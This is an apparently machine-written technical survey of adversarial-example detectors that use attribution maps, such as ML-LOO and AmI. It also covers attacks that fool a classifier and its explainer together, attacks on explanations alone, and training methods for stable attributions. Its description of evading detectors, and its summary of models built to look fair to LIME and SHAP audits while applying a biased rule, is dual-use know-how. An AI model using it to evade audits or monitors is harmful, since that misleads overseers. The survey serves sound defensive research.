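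## Detecting adversarial inputs from their attributions

A defender can try to reject adversarial inputs as they arrive instead of retraining the network. Several detectors do this by inspecting attributions, on the premise that an adversarial input gets its label for unusual reasons, so its attribution map should look unusual too. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) argue in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* that in face recognition, an attacked photograph still shows the same eyes and nose, so something else must account for the wrong name. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) argue in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* that attacks mostly change non-robust features, so a wrong label should depend on these features more than a correct one does.

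It is plausible, but not guaranteed, that attributions differ between adversarial and clean inputs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, ordinary networks also use non-robust features on clean images, so the difference is one of degree. In a linear model, the saliency map doesn't differ at all, because the gradient is the same at every input.

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an input raises both rates. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random adversarial input receives a higher score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

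### The spread of leave-one-out scores

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the leave-one-out scores of single pixel values were more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones. They measured the spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They conjectured that attacks push images into an unstable region where single pixels matter more.

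This simple version works only near the decision boundary. An attacker can keep perturbing the image until the network is almost certain of the wrong class, and removing one pixel then hardly changes the probability. ML-LOO therefore also computes leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, using each neuron's activation in place of the class probability. These scores come from the same images with one pixel removed, so they need no extra runs of the network. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images then uses the spread of each neuron's scores to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

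Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on six attacks. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detection rates were:

| Attack | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Fast gradient sign | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Jacobian saliency attack | 46% | 82% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Boundary attack (uses only predicted labels) | 92% | 99% | 99% |

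ML-LOO did worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a DenseNet, it caught 66% of Carlini–Wagner examples at a 5% false-positive rate and only 7% at a 1% rate.

The columns for low false-positive rates matter most in practice, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial. A detector with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 98 adversarial inputs and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

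### SHAP signatures and an ensemble of explainers

Fidel and colleagues attribute the prediction to the neurons of the last hidden layer instead of to pixels. For their CIFAR-10 network, SHAP gives each of 64 neurons a value for each of ten classes. These 640 values are the image's signature, and a small neural network learns to tell clean signatures from adversarial ones. In one example, an attack made the network classify a car as a cat, and the image's signature mixed parts of the usual car and cat patterns.

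The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector only on that type, the overall AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973. The detector evidently learned something these attacks have in common.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, use four attribution methods based on backpropagation, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A separate convolutional network inspects the attribution maps from each method, a fifth inspects the image itself, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) combines the five results. If the forest flags an image as adversarial, the system adds random noise to some of the pixels with the largest attributions and classifies the result. There is some evidence for this repair step, since blanking the 5% of pixels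 with the largest gradients cut the success rate of three attacks from 100% to between 64% and 67%.

The detector was tested on eight versions of five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, another $L_2$ attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. It fell to about 0.8 for $L_2$ attacks transferred from another classifier.

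Attribution maps seem to help most when the perturbation is hard to see in the pixels. On $L_\infty$ attacks, the network given only the image already had an AUC of at least 0.98, so attributions were hardly necessary. On DeepFool, it had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the network given the best attribution map.

### The rise and fall of AmI

The most closely examined detector is the one that Tao and colleagues proposed, AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability". It looks for neurons tied to facial attributes in VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, and works as follows:

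1. Replace one attribute of a face, such as the nose, with the same attribute from other people. Keep the neurons whose activations change more than the median for their layer.
2. Copy the original nose onto other faces. Keep the neurons that change no more than the median.
3. Call the neurons that pass both tests the witnesses for that attribute.
4. Build a second network by strengthening the witnesses and weakening other neurons that are unusually active.
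5. Run both networks on each new photograph and flag it if they disagree about the person.

The second test is there because a neuron that responds to a new nose may also respond to many other things. Ten photographs were enough to find the witnesses, and no layer had more than 20 witnesses for any attribute.

Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial examples across seven attacks, with 9.91% false positives. The attacks included visible patches, adversarial glasses, three Carlini–Wagner attacks and two gradient sign attacks. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and flags it if the prediction changes. It detected 55% of adversarial examples, with 23.32% false positives.

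The ablation casts some doubt on the role of the facial attributes. Weakening the other neurons alone still caught between 71% and 99% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, while strengthening the witness neurons alone caught as few as 8%. Perhaps the second network works largely because any suitable disturbance changes the predicted labels of many adversarial examples, which is also how feature squeezing works.

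Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, showed that AmI is not robust. Carlini picked a wrong person at random as the target, made a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network alone, and checked whether AmI's second network agreed. If it did not, Carlini tried another target. The search always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the resulting images, although it wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. No pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a third of the limit used in most earlier work.

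Both sets of numbers can be right. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 3%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of attempts. But an attacker needs only one success, and an attacker with a copy of both networks can make the failed attempts in private. A high detection rate on a fixed set of examples therefore gives little protection against someone who can retry.

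### Retuning AmI

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objecting that Carlini had evaluated only examples on which both networks gave the same wrong answer. This objection is weak because an attacker would keep exactly those examples. More importantly, Ma et al. could not reproduce AmI's published detection rates with its published settings.

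The trouble lay in a parameter called $\beta$, which controls how much the second network strengthens the witnesses. It multiplies a witness activation $v$ by

$$2.15 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witness activations in that layer and $\min$ is presumably the smallest of them. Tao and colleagues gave $\beta$ as 60. For a neuron five standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.23 at $\beta = 60$ and 1.78 at $\beta = 5$, so a smaller $\beta$ disturbs the network more.

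Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, extended the work. They matched the published rates only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks:

| Attack | Published rate | Rate at $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
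| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Defenders cannot choose $\beta$ this way, because they don't know in advance which attack they will face. It is also unclear which value of $\beta$ produced the published false-positive rate.

Ma and Ye then used Carlini's code to generate attacks and found three examples that AmI missed at $\beta = 60$ but caught at $\beta = 5$. They present this as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's conditions, but in their own table of results, AmI at $\beta = 5$ also flagged about 92% of the inputs that the original network classified correctly (4,948 of 5,385). A detector that flagged 92% of inputs at random would catch all three examples 78% of the time.

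The 5,385 inputs were failed attacks, not untouched photographs, but Ma and Ye count such inputs as benign. AmI flagged all 1,320 successful attacks on the original network in the same run, so retrying blindly would probably take much longer at this setting. But a face-recognition system that rejects nine out of ten correct identifications would be useless. The results also changed with the operating system and the software library, although these comparisons used only a few images each.

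### Fooling the classifier and the map together

Carlini's attack did not need to consider AmI's explanation of the face. An attacker can also include the explanation in the objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, search within an $L_\infty$ limit for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda\, \|g(x) - m\|_2^2,$$

where $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, $g(x)$ is the attribution map and $m$ is the map the attacker wants. If $m$ is the original image's map, the label changes while the explanation looks normal.

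The attack takes PGD steps on this combined loss. Changing a saliency map requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the ReLU's derivative with a smooth approximation during the attack. They also found that it helps to run several hundred steps of an ordinary attack before repairing the map.

The joint attack targeted two ImageNet classifiers and four explainers: the saliency map, CAM, MASK and RTS. CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights a network's last feature maps by the weights of its final layer. MASK searches for a small region that the prediction depends on, and RTS trains a second network to predict such a region directly. The attack reached the chosen class for between 96% and 100% of 1,000 images, compared with 100% for plain PGD.

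The maps also stayed close to the originals. One measure of overlap is the area both maps highlight divided by the area either highlights. For ResNet-50 with MASK, this overlap was 0.21 after plain PGD and 0.65 after the joint attack. With RTS, it was 0.29 and 0.93, respectively. On a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between classifier and explainer. Each explainer captures only part of what the network does, so the two are only partly linked and an attacker can manipulate them separately. To test this, they set the attack's targets to a random class and a map with a randomly placed patch. The attack still reached the target class for 99% to 100% of images, and the resulting maps were closer to the random patches than to the original maps.

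Completeness only partly closes this gap. If Integrated Gradients explains the same class before and after an attack, the scores must change by at least as much in total as the output does. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar bound and conclude that fooling the classifier conflicts with preserving the map, though not enough to rule out an attack. In practice the conflict can disappear, because a map usually explains whichever class the network predicted, and the network may be almost certain both before and after. The two sets of scores then have nearly the same total, so completeness does not require the map to change.

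Images made to fool one explainer rarely fooled another. For instance, an image made to preserve its CAM map usually had an abnormal MASK map. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several explainers at once, but they acknowledge that an attacker could include all of them in the loss. They also trained RTS to produce different maps for clean and attacked images, and the joint attack then stopped producing normal-looking maps.

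A later version uses one perturbation for many images. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a network to generate a perturbation that changes the prediction for most images while disturbing their attribution maps as little as possible. On ImageNet, these perturbations changed 76% to 85% of predictions.

The universal attack improved the match with the original maps less than the attacks on single images did. This is not surprising, since one pattern has to preserve thousands of different maps. With a DenseNet and CAM, the overlap with the original maps was 0.63, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 for two earlier universal attacks that ignored the explainer. The largest gains were on chest X-rays with RTS, where the overlap was 0.85, compared with 0.72 for the better of the two earlier attacks.

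### Adaptive attacks on the detectors

Neither joint attack was tested against ML-LOO or the SHAP detector. An attribution map that looks normal to a person, or overlaps well with the original, may still have an unusual statistical spread. But an attacker can adapt the same method to target a detector by replacing the explainer's term in the loss with the detector's output.

Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to evade feature squeezing. Different kinds of squeezing detected between 75% and 99% of the images from their basic joint attack on MASK and RTS. They then added a term that kept the prediction stable under squeezing or, for reduced colour depth, used a similar two-stage search. Detection fell to between 3% and 52%, while the attribution maps stayed about as close to the originals as before.

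Wang and colleagues have partially tested their own ensemble of explainers. They chose a random forest partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so they attacked the networks that feed the forest, one at a time, and checked whether the resulting images also escaped detection by the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-10, 26% to 34% of the images did, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 33% to 45% did. Only about 10% of the images that escaped also fooled the classifier.

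This is encouraging, but an attacker could mount a stronger attack by targeting the classifier and several of the networks in a single loss. If all the networks classify the image as clean, the forest receives the same evidence as it would from a clean image, so the attacker does not need a gradient through the forest. The researchers could not attack one of the four attribution methods directly because they could not differentiate it twice. But on Fashion-MNIST, its network still missed 93% of the images made to evade the Integrated Gradients network.

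Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and noted that they would not be trivial, because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. An attacker may not need to differentiate it. Everything after the last hidden layer depends only on that layer's activations $h$, so two images with the same activations have the same label and the same signature. An attacker who wants a car to pass as a cat can take a clean picture of a cat, $z$, and minimise

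$$\|h(x + \delta) - h(z)\|_2^2,$$

which needs only ordinary gradients. Whether a small perturbation can match the activations closely enough to evade the detector would have to be tested. The argument also means that the signature contains no information that the activations lack, although it may present that information in a form that is easier to learn from.

The six attacks that the table lists for ML-LOO target only the classifier. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector for relying on an extra neural network, because a white-box attacker could fool both networks at once. The same concern applies to their own detector, a logistic regression. Each leave-one-out score is the difference between two network outputs, so an attacker can compute how a change to the image would affect the spread of the scores. The exact calculation requires over 3,000 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image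 at every step, but a random sample of pixels would give an estimate.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses attributions to detect attacks on networks of connected devices. It computes SHAP values for network traffic and uses an autoencoder, trained without labels, to recognise abnormal values. The paper compares this method with a model trained on fast gradient sign examples, which is a weak baseline.

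A proof would avoid the cycle of detectors and new attacks. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, provide what they describe as the first provable protection against attacks that change the prediction while preserving the explanation. Earlier guarantees for attributions mostly covered attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction. Their method applies to classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the input, such as a text with most of its words masked. If the input has $d$ features and each subset $z$ contains $k$ of them, the attribution for feature $i$ and the winning label $\hat{y}$ is

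$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{P}\big(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid i \in z\big),$$

where $h$ is the base classifier. In words, it is the share of votes for the winning label among the subsets that contain the feature, divided by the number of features. The scores add up to the winning label's share of all votes. The classifier has already collected these votes, so the attribution adds only about 0.03 seconds.

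This score makes it hard to hide a changed word, because subsets without that word vote as before. Any new votes for the wrong label must come from subsets that contain the changed word. For example, a ten-word text has 45 pairs of words, of which 24 might vote for the correct label and 21 for the wrong one. An attacker changes one word, which belongs to nine pairs, four of which already voted for the wrong label. If all nine now vote for the wrong label, it wins by 26 to 19 and the changed word gets a score of 0.1, the highest possible.

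A careful attacker would convert only two pairs and win by 23 to 22. The changed word's score would then be 0.067, above the average of 0.051, but another word could outrank it. The strength of any guarantee therefore depends on both the vote margin and the number of changed features.

The protection suits attacks on a few words or pixels. It cannot help against an ordinary $L_\infty$ attack, which changes nearly every pixel and so leaves no unchanged subsets whose votes would stay the same. Wang and Jia also solve a different problem from ML-LOO or AmI. Their scores help locate the altered words once an attack is suspected, but a high score alone does not show that an attack took place, because every clean text also has a highest-scoring word.

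## Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

An attacker can change an attribution map while the predicted label stays the same. This is the reverse of a joint attack on a classifier and its explainer, which changes the label while the map stays normal. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has tampered with the image, the doctor may take the sample from the wrong place even if the network's diagnosis is right.

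Attribution robustness at radius $r$ means that the attribution map stays similar for every input within distance $r$ of the original. Prediction robustness requires the same of the label. A label either changes or doesn't, but comparing maps requires a measure of similarity. Ghorbani and colleagues count how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels two maps share, or correlate their rankings of all the pixels. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use a limit on the rate of change. If $A(x)$ is the map at $x$, they require

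$$\|A(x) - A(\tilde x)\|_2 \leq \lambda\, \|x - \tilde x\|_2$$

for every input $\tilde x$ within the radius, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a more robust map.

### Stable attributions imply stable scores, but not the reverse

Suppose the attributions satisfy completeness, as those of Integrated Gradients do, and the baseline $x'$ and the class $c$ stay fixed. The attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$ at the original input and to $S_c(\tilde x) - S_c(x')$ at the nearby one. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the baseline's score, so

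$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x)| = \Big|\sum_i \big(A_i(x) - A_i(\tilde x)\big)\Big| \leq \sum_i |A_i(x) - A_i(\tilde x)|.$$

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to connect the two kinds of robustness. If no allowed perturbation changes the attributions by more than 1 in total, none can change the class score by more than 1.

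The label depends on the gap between two scores, so a guarantee about the label must use attributions for that gap. The label cannot change as long as those attributions change by less than the gap. In the earlier linear example, the minimal $L_\infty$ perturbation changed the attributions by $1.12 + 0.28 = 1.4$, which equals the gap and is the minimum the bound requires for the label to change.

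A robust saliency map does not guarantee a robust prediction, because saliency maps are not complete. For example, a linear model has the same saliency map at every input, so the map is perfectly robust, but the fast gradient sign method can still change the label.

Even with completeness, a stable output does not imply stable attributions. For example, a small ReLU network can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1.01)$, $x_2$ is the larger feature along the whole path from a zero baseline, so Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1.01 to $x_2$. At $(1.01, 1)$, the attributions are 1.01 and 0. The output is 1.01 at both points and each feature has changed by only 0.01, but all the attribution has moved from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

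The prediction can be very robust at the same point. If the model assigns the positive class whenever the maximum exceeds 0.5, an attacker has to change a feature by at least 0.51 to alter the label at $(1, 1.01)$, which is about 50 times the change that reversed the attributions.

### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani and colleagues search for a perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} D\big(A(x), A(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with the label unchanged,}$$

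where $D$ measures the difference between two maps. They tried three versions of $D$. The first rewards lower attributions for the pixels that originally scored highest, and the second rewards moving the map's centre of mass. The third rewards more attribution inside a region that the attacker chooses.

The search runs up to 300 PGD steps on $D$ and keeps the image with the most altered map among those that still get the original label. Like the joint attacks, it needs a smooth substitute for the ReLU, here the softplus function $\log(1 + e^{\beta t})/\beta$, which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The resulting images also distort the maps of the original ReLU network.

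"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on the explanations that saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave for 512 ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT passes contributions back through the network relative to a reference input. In one case, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

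Random noise of the same size left the original and new maps with less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels in common. This figure exaggerates the visible damage, because the top-ranked pixels can change while the highlighted region stays in place. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a typical 224-by-224 image, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the map's centre of mass matched visible changes better.

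In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues let the attacker choose the entire map. Their attack minimises

$$\|A(x + \delta) - A_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 + \gamma\, \|S(x + \delta) - S(x)\|_2^2,$$

so it keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones as well as keeping the label. Singh and colleagues illustrate the attack with photographs of three bird species. They manipulated the maps of Integrated Gradients and of variants of Grad-CAM and SHAP towards the same target, and the network still named every bird correctly.

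All these attacks need the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes one that needs only the network's predictions and explanations. To attack a picture of a dog, it finds the second most likely class, say "cat", and takes a cat picture that the network classifies with high confidence. It then blends the cat picture's highest-scoring pixels faintly into the dog picture, in a single step. This changed the maps of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer considerably more than random noise did. However, the blending weight went up to 15%, which can change a pixel by up to 38 brightness steps, so the stronger versions are not comparable with an attack limited to 8 steps.

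### Curvature

An attack on the prediction exploits a large gradient, whereas an attack on a gradient map exploits a gradient that changes quickly. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It is zero for a linear model. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest, and found them to be roughly perpendicular. This helps to explain how an attacker can alter the map without disturbing the label.

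They also argue that having many features makes maps fragile. For a one-layer model $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in each derivative is

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

With $\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, this change grows with the number of features, as does the effect of the fast gradient sign method. But the relative change is the same for every feature, so the whole map becomes stronger or weaker while its pattern stays the same. The researchers normalise their maps, which removes this kind of change. A visible change requires at least two units, so that influence can shift from one to the other, as in the $\max$ example. Bhusal and colleagues derive a stability bound for the saliency map from the same one-layer model, so their analysis has the same gap.

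*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) restates a result by Dombrowski and colleagues for deeper networks. In a network with softplus units, the gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance moved along the surface that the score traces out over the inputs, where $C$ depends on the weights. A lower $\beta$ guarantees a steadier map, but the guarantee disappears as $\beta$ grows and the units approach ReLUs.

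Wang and colleagues similarly show that, to a first approximation, the saliency map within radius $r$ changes by at most $r$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value. They also present a theorem that a limit on how fast the score changes limits how fast the saliency map changes. This theorem cannot be right as stated, because the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ never changes faster than its inputs, but its gradient jumps from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ over an arbitrarily small step.

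### Models built to deceive explainers

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack and colleagues change the model instead of the input. Both explainers query the model on altered copies of a record, and many of these copies look unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A dishonest model owner can train a detector to separate real records from such copies. The model then applies a biased rule, such as deciding by race, to records that look real, and a harmless rule to the rest. LIME and SHAP mostly sample the harmless rule, so their scores can point to harmless features even though the biased rule decides real applications.

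Attribution robustness is no defence here, because an explanation can be perfectly stable and still describe the wrong rule. The attacker also controls the model rather than one image, and wants to get the model past an audit.

### Smoother networks and smoother maps

The simplest remedy is to replace the ReLUs with softplus units. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient of the $\max$ function becomes $(0.48, 0.52)$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and $(0.52, 0.48)$ at $(1.01, 1)$, so the map barely changes between the two points. But the replacement also changes the function, raising the output at both points from 1.01 to about 1.07, and the steadier map describes this new function.

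SmoothGrad has a similar effect without changing the network. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad's $\lambda$ is at most $2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ is the largest absolute score the model can give and $\sigma$ is the noise level. In their tests, SmoothGrad and a version with uniform noise were more robust on most measures than saliency maps and Integrated Gradients.

They also propose a training penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. Computing the full Hessian is expensive, so they use the approximation

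$$H \approx J\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\,J^\top,$$

where $J$ contains the input gradients of the class scores and $p$ the class probabilities. They report steadier maps without a significant loss of accuracy. The approximation treats each class score as locally linear, so all its curvature comes from the softmax. It does not register the jumps between a ReLU network's linear regions, which caused the trouble in the $\max$ example.

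*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) penalises changes in the attributions directly. In outline, it minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_i |A_i(x + \delta) - A_i(x)|,$$

where $A$ is the Integrated Gradients map and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty. If the attributions explain the loss instead of a class score, completeness implies that $L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ cannot exceed $L(\theta, x, y)$ plus the total change in attributions. With $\lambda$ of at least 1, the objective is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to reduce. A penalty that stabilises the map this way should also protect the prediction.

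Singh and colleagues instead train the gradient of the correct class to resemble the image. If the gradient stays close to the image throughout a small region, then by the triangle inequality it cannot change much there. Their loss also pushes the gradient of the highest-scoring incorrect class away from the image, and they apply it to images perturbed by a PGD-style search. This method risks producing uninformative maps, because a map that copied its image exactly would be as stable as the image but would contain no information about the model.

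They attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of networks trained in these ways. Each cell below lists the overlap between the map's highest-scoring pixels before and after this attack, followed by the network's accuracy under a separate 40-step PGD attack on the predicted label.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 69% / 20% | 38% / 0% |
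| Penalty on attribution change | – | – | 75% / 75% | 65% / 24% |
| Adversarial training | 69% / 44% | 40% / 50% | 86% / 87% | 81% / 70% |
| Gradient resembling the image | 93% / 38% | 61% / 44% | 92% / 85% | 80% / 33% |

Accuracy under attack and the stability of explanations usually rise together, but not always. On SVHN, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 50% but cut the overlap by a third. The rank correlation over all pixels barely changed (56.5 to 55.6), so the change was mostly among the top pixels. On the flower photographs, the last two methods produced almost equally stable maps, but one network was more than twice as accurate under attack as the other.

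That last result is consistent with the completeness bound, because the bound concerns the sum of absolute changes in the attributions, while overlap compares only their rankings. If an attack halved every attribution, the overlap would still be 100%, even though the score could have fallen substantially.

### Adversarial training and output changes

In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on two kinds of stability, as well as on readability and faithfulness. Adversarial training made saliency maps sparser. On CIFAR-10, their Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, where 0 means all pixels score the same and a value near 1 means a single pixel has all the attribution. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image.

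But the maps did worse on relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and takes the largest value over nearby inputs with the same label. A high value means that the map can change a lot while the outputs barely move:

| Saliency maps | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
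| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off here, and recommend their blurring block to reduce it. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

The measure itself may produce some of this trade-off. Adversarial training makes class scores change less, and the measure divides by that change. If the same perturbation changes two networks' maps equally but changes one network's scores half as much, that network's result is twice as bad. The numerator divides the change in each pixel's attribution by its original value, so tiny changes can also produce large values in a sparse map, where many attributions are near zero. The figures do not show that a person would see more change in the maps of an adversarially trained network.

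### Stability from the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues obtained stable gradient maps in May 2026 without a penalty, by training with a high learning rate. To see why this works, suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta a$, so training moves away from the minimum if the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Training with a high learning rate can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat with respect to the weights. Earlier work had linked this flatness to low sensitivity to the input, roughly because the first layer multiplies the input by the weights.

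Their proof that this lowers input curvature needs several assumptions, including that a ratio of signal to sensitivity does not fall as the learning rate rises. It also relies on upper bounds, and lowering an upper bound on the curvature does not guarantee lower curvature. The experiments are better evidence. The sensitivity score below is the largest distance an attack achieved between two maps after scaling both to length one, with a small correction for changes in the output. It is 0 for identical maps and about 1.4 for maps at right angles. All the networks were trained from scratch on ImageNette.

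| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
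| Smoother units added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For the ResNet-50, the fall from 0.61 to 0.10 corresponds to the angle between the maps shrinking from about 36 degrees to 6. The high learning rate matched the gradient-size penalty with about a quarter of the training compute. The paper calls that penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but its formula is essentially the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used. In the last row, the steadiest ResNet-50 maps came from a network that was guessing among ten classes, so maps shouldn't be judged by stability alone.

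The comparison somewhat favours the high learning rate, because the other methods used the low one. Several of them failed to train at higher rates. The gains were also less consistent on other data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high rate reduced the sensitivity of saliency maps from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18, and Integrated Gradients became slightly less stable (0.11 to 0.14). On the small STL-10 dataset, the sensitivity of a transformer's saliency maps fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

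The method often failed for explanations that use a transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients. When Mehrpanah and colleagues combined the weights across layers with a technique called attention rollout, the high learning rate raised sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.35. The softmax makes each set of attention weights add up to one. An attacker can change the weights only slightly if they stay nearly equal, but a high learning rate allows them to concentrate on a few patches, and then an attacker can change them much more. Adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention from 0.14 to 0.10, but average attention stayed almost exactly uniform, and a uniform map is stable without showing which patches mattered.

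The high learning rate helped again when softmax attention was replaced with a version whose weights don't have to add up to one, but only with one of the activation functions tested. This version was also already worse at the low learning rate, where its last-layer attention had a sensitivity of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for softmax attention.

### Unstable maps and unstable models

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves object to calling these maps broken. A saliency map is supposed to give the network's sensitivity at one input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly gives the sensitivity there. If the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed, so they attribute the fragility to the network.

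This is right for saliency maps, and it counts against smoothing a map merely to make it steadier, but it is not right for attributions in general. In the $\max$ example, with absent features set to zero, the exact Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.51 at $(1, 1.01)$, and 0.51 and 0.50 at $(1.01, 1)$. They satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does, but they change by a total of 0.02, compared with 2.02 for Integrated Gradients. They change less because they also include each feature's effect without the other, and either feature alone would give nearly the full output. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and here the assumptions determine whether the explanation is stable.

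In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate the weaknesses of the method from those of the network. They propose to compare maps only between inputs with similar outputs, meaning inputs that satisfy

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde x)| \leq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \leq \rho.$$

The method's score is the average distance between the map at $x$ and the maps at these inputs. The researchers train a separate generative network for each image to find the inputs.

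Completeness is a good reason for the first condition. When a class score changes by 5, complete attributions must change by at least 5 in total, and it would be unfair to blame the method for that. But Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large $\tau$, and use a value of 5 for their example images, so their measurement still includes much of this forced change. Their training loss, as printed, also penalises images whose score has fallen by less than $\tau$ and does not penalise larger falls, which is the opposite of the definition. This could be a misprint, since they report score differences within the limit.

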